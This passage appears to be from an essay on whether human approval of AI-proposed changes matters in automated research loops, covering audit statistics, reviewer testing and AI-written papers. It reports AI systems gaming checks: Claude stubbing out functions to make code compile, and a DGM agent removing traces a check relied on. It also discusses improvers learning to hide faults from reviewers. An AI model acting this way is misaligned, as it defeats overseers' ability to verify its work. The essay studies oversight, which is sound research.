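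OpenAI's figures include a clearer case of people changing the direction of research. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra models because of evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, so the total fell only slightly. If people affected only the pace of research, a restriction would delay the same work, but researchers here seem to have switched to other work. The data cover only one week, and OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with this explanation.

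OpenAI is also working toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. People might still approve those questions, but approving is a smaller role than choosing. If AI narrows 1,000 possible questions down to eight and a person picks one, the AI has supplied about seven of the ten bits of information needed to select that question.

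### Two papers that failed review

People can also choose the research question, leave all the work to AI and judge the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that other researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main question from each paper, six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the AI-written papers as they would grade conference submissions.

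The agents did all the engineering except for one fault in the scaffold, which the researchers had to fix. The agents repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author called the experimental choices "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

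This approval step rejected work that would have passed an automatic check of whether the experiments ran. Before the results came in, the median forecast among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so rejection seemed likely but not certain. At those odds, each rejection provided about half a bit of information.

The authors' two rejections can't show how well they distinguish good papers from bad ones, because someone who rejects everything would also have rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the agents' own AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. The human authors gave specific reasons, which is better evidence that they were judging quality. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar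 problems.

The AI reviewer's rejections had little effect on the agents. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a new approach, even though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

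### Rare vetoes

None of these studies removed or varied human approval in an improvement loop while keeping everything else the same. The study by He and colleagues comes closest, because human review fell at their company, but the fall wasn't random and the company was building products for customers. Kirgis and colleagues had people judge the final papers, but built nothing further on those verdicts. Without a test that replaces human approval in a real improvement loop, low rejection rates can't rule out that approval is valuable even if people almost never reject a change.

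That reply is right about the arithmetic. Suppose the water company's improver proposes 1,000 changes, of which 999 would each save $1,000 and one would cause $2 million of damage. A reviewer who costs $200 per change rejects only the harmful one. She approves 99.9% of the changes and supplies only 0.011 bits per verdict, yet her review lets the company gain about $800,000 instead of losing about $1 million.

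A careless reviewer would have nearly the same record, with 1,000 approvals instead of 999, and the two records would be identical until the dangerous change arrived. The reply is therefore hard to test with ordinary data, and it could justify keeping any approval step, even a useless one. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted might have come from people who read every line or none.

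The company can tell the two reviewers apart by planting harmful changes among the real ones and counting how many each catches. If a reviewer catches all 20 planted changes, the company can be about 95% confident that she would catch at least 86% of similar changes. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related proposal called "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI to sabotage its research and sees whether anything stops the AI. They point out that this mainly tests automated oversight, not whether the people involved understand the work.

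A small number of random audits can reliably find a widespread problem but not a rare one. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if people don't properly understand 25% of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one example. If the share is 5%, it takes 90 audits. At one in 1,000, the same formula gives about 4,600, so a company worried about a single catastrophic change can't rely on random checks.

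### Changes that nobody proposes

Human approval may also work by discouraging proposals that would be rejected. If the AI proposing changes can predict that a reviewer will refuse any change that deletes safety checks, it may stop proposing such changes. The reviewer then approves everything, so her decisions provide no information, but her standards still affect every version.

Something like this may have happened during the Bun translation. Claude had begun replacing difficult functions with empty ones to make code compile, and writing long comments to defend its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the behavior stopped within a few hours. He doesn't say whether the writers stopped producing such code or the reviewers caught it all. Either way, the effect came from AI reviewers enforcing a written rule, so it didn't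 depend on a person judging each change.

A person's presence can have this effect only if the improver can predict what that person would refuse. A frozen model that starts each task without notes on earlier refusals can't learn a particular reviewer's preferences, but the engineers who submit its work can learn them and may discard weak changes before anyone else sees them. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully, and they expect the prospect of an audit to have a similar effect on researchers.

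An improver that anticipates its reviewer may also learn to propose what gets approved instead of what is good, as one of the DGM's agents did when it removed the traces that a check relied on. A high approval rate could then mean that the improver has become better at hiding faults.

Researchers could measure how the expectation of human review affects an AI improver by comparing its proposals instead of the verdicts on them. They would run the same loop many times in an isolated environment and, in half of the runs, tell the improver that a person will review its changes. In every run, a program would apply the same acceptance rule and no person would review the changes. If the improver proposed fewer harmful changes when it expected a reviewer, the difference would show how much an approval requirement can filter before anyone gives a verdict.
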